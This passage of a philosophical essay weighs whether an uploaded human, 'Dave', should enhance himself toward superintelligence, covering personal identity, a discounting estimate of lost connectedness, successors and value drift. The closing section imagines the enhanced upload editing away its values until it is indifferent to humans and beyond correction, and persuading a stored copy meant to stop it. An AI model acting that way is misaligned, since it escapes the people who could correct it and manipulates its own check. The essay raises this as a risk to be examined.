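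The remaining option is to give up on personal survival. Weir quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2005 that we might be satisfied if some parts or aspects of ourselves survived and flourished, even if we no longer counted as the same person. Weir thinks this would appeal to few people. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than by leaving digital replicas that aren't him. He adds that anyone who values psychological continuity for its own sake should prefer enhancements that preserve as much of it as possible.

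Weir's conclusion is a little too strong, because people who value continuity usually value other things too. A shy student may think it well worth going abroad, even though she knows she will come back with different opinions and friends. Dave could likewise accept some loss of himself in return for knowledge or happiness. But Weir is right that the loss grows with the size of the change, and only very large changes would make Dave the equal of a superintelligent machine.

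### What would Dave gain?

Chalmers argues that people prefer integration to extinction, isolation or inferiority because they want to be the machines' peers themselves. If the superintelligence at the end of the chain is not Dave, or is hardly connected to him, he has helped create another superior being without getting what he wanted.

Dave might still gain from the stages in between. Each enhancement would mostly benefit someone very like the person who chose it, so it could be reasonable for each successive Dave to take the next step, even if the first Dave would have had little interest in the last.

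A rough calculation shows what he would be trading. Suppose Dave cares about each future year in proportion to how much of his present self will remain in it. If he goes through one stage a year and keeps 95% each time, his whole future is worth

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19

years with his mind unchanged, even if he lives for ever. If he remains an ordinary upload under the care of kindly machines, and ordinary life changes him by only 1% a year, the same sum comes to 99. By this measure, the enhanced life would have to be more than five times as good to be the better choice. Its quality might also keep rising. If each year were at least 5.3% better than the last, the improvement would make up for the fading connection indefinitely.

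The rates are invented, and Dave would have to judge the quality of a superintelligent life by the standards he has now. He can understand why it would be good to be free of pain or to read every book he has ever wanted to, but not pleasures that require a mind far beyond his own. He might also care equally about every part of his future that is continuous with him, in which case the discount disappears. But if connectedness matters as Parfit thought, staying inferior to machines that treat him well looks much better than it did in Chalmers's comparison.

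The obvious compromise is for Dave to enhance himself slowly and protect what matters most to him. He could become cleverer than any human has ever been and keep his marriage, his sense of humour and most of his memories. But he might not keep up with machines that had no former self to preserve, or with uploads who didn't mind losing theirs. Chalmers argued that a biological core would hold people back. A core of unchangeable memories and values might too, though probably much less, because an upload could store old memories using few resources while redesigning the way it reasoned.

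### Settling for a successor

On Chalmers's deflationary view, no deep fact settles whether we survive, so Dave can care about the superintelligence however few links remain. He might think of it as a successor, much as parents think of their children. Schneider told Horgan that after hundreds of years of being herself she might want a change. She said she might enhance herself even knowing that it could end her existence, because her "descendant" could live until the end of the universe. She also notes that someone who believes there is no self might want a successor with a higher form of consciousness.

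Dave has to decide now whether he endorses creating the superintelligence, based on what he can know about it. Its later approval would not be a good reason to create it, since almost any mind will approve of having come into existence. He might know that it would be kind, curious and fond of music, or that at every stage it would take care over the next one. That may be enough for someone who has lived for centuries and wants something new, but it is less attractive to a forty-year-old who agreed to upload because he was afraid of dying.

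If a successor is enough, Dave also has less reason to upload. He could instead try to make sure engineers give a new AI good values, or he could raise a child. Unlike these successors, an enhanced upload would begin with his memories and unfinished projects, but in the worked example, those are almost gone by the end.

### Growing apart from everyone else

Chalmers expects systems that begin as humans to keep basic human values, which is one reason he prefers them to AI designed from scratch. But values fade along with memories if nothing protects them. A fast upload that could edit its own mind might lose its values quickly, with nobody around to notice. Ordinary people would seem very slow to Dave, and if he spent most of his life with other fast minds, he would have little reason to care what anyone else thought.

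Each edit could seem sensible at the time. Dave might remove his boredom to work longer, then his guilt about neglecting his friends, then his need for their approval. Each edit would change the Dave who decided on the next one, so he would find it easier and easier to agree. He could end up as a powerful being that was indifferent to humans, even though nobody would have chosen to create one at the start.

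Growing apart isn't always bad. A person who gave up cruelty or prejudice would also become less like some of the people around him, and human values have changed for the better before. But if a very powerful upload's values changed for the worse, nobody else could easily correct them. Dave could slow down regularly to live among ordinary people, or let others approve the changes before he made them. He could also store a copy of himself from before the first edit, wake it from time to time, and give it the power to stop him. The copy would still have his old values, but it would be judging a mind it couldn't understand, and the enhanced Dave would know how to persuade it.
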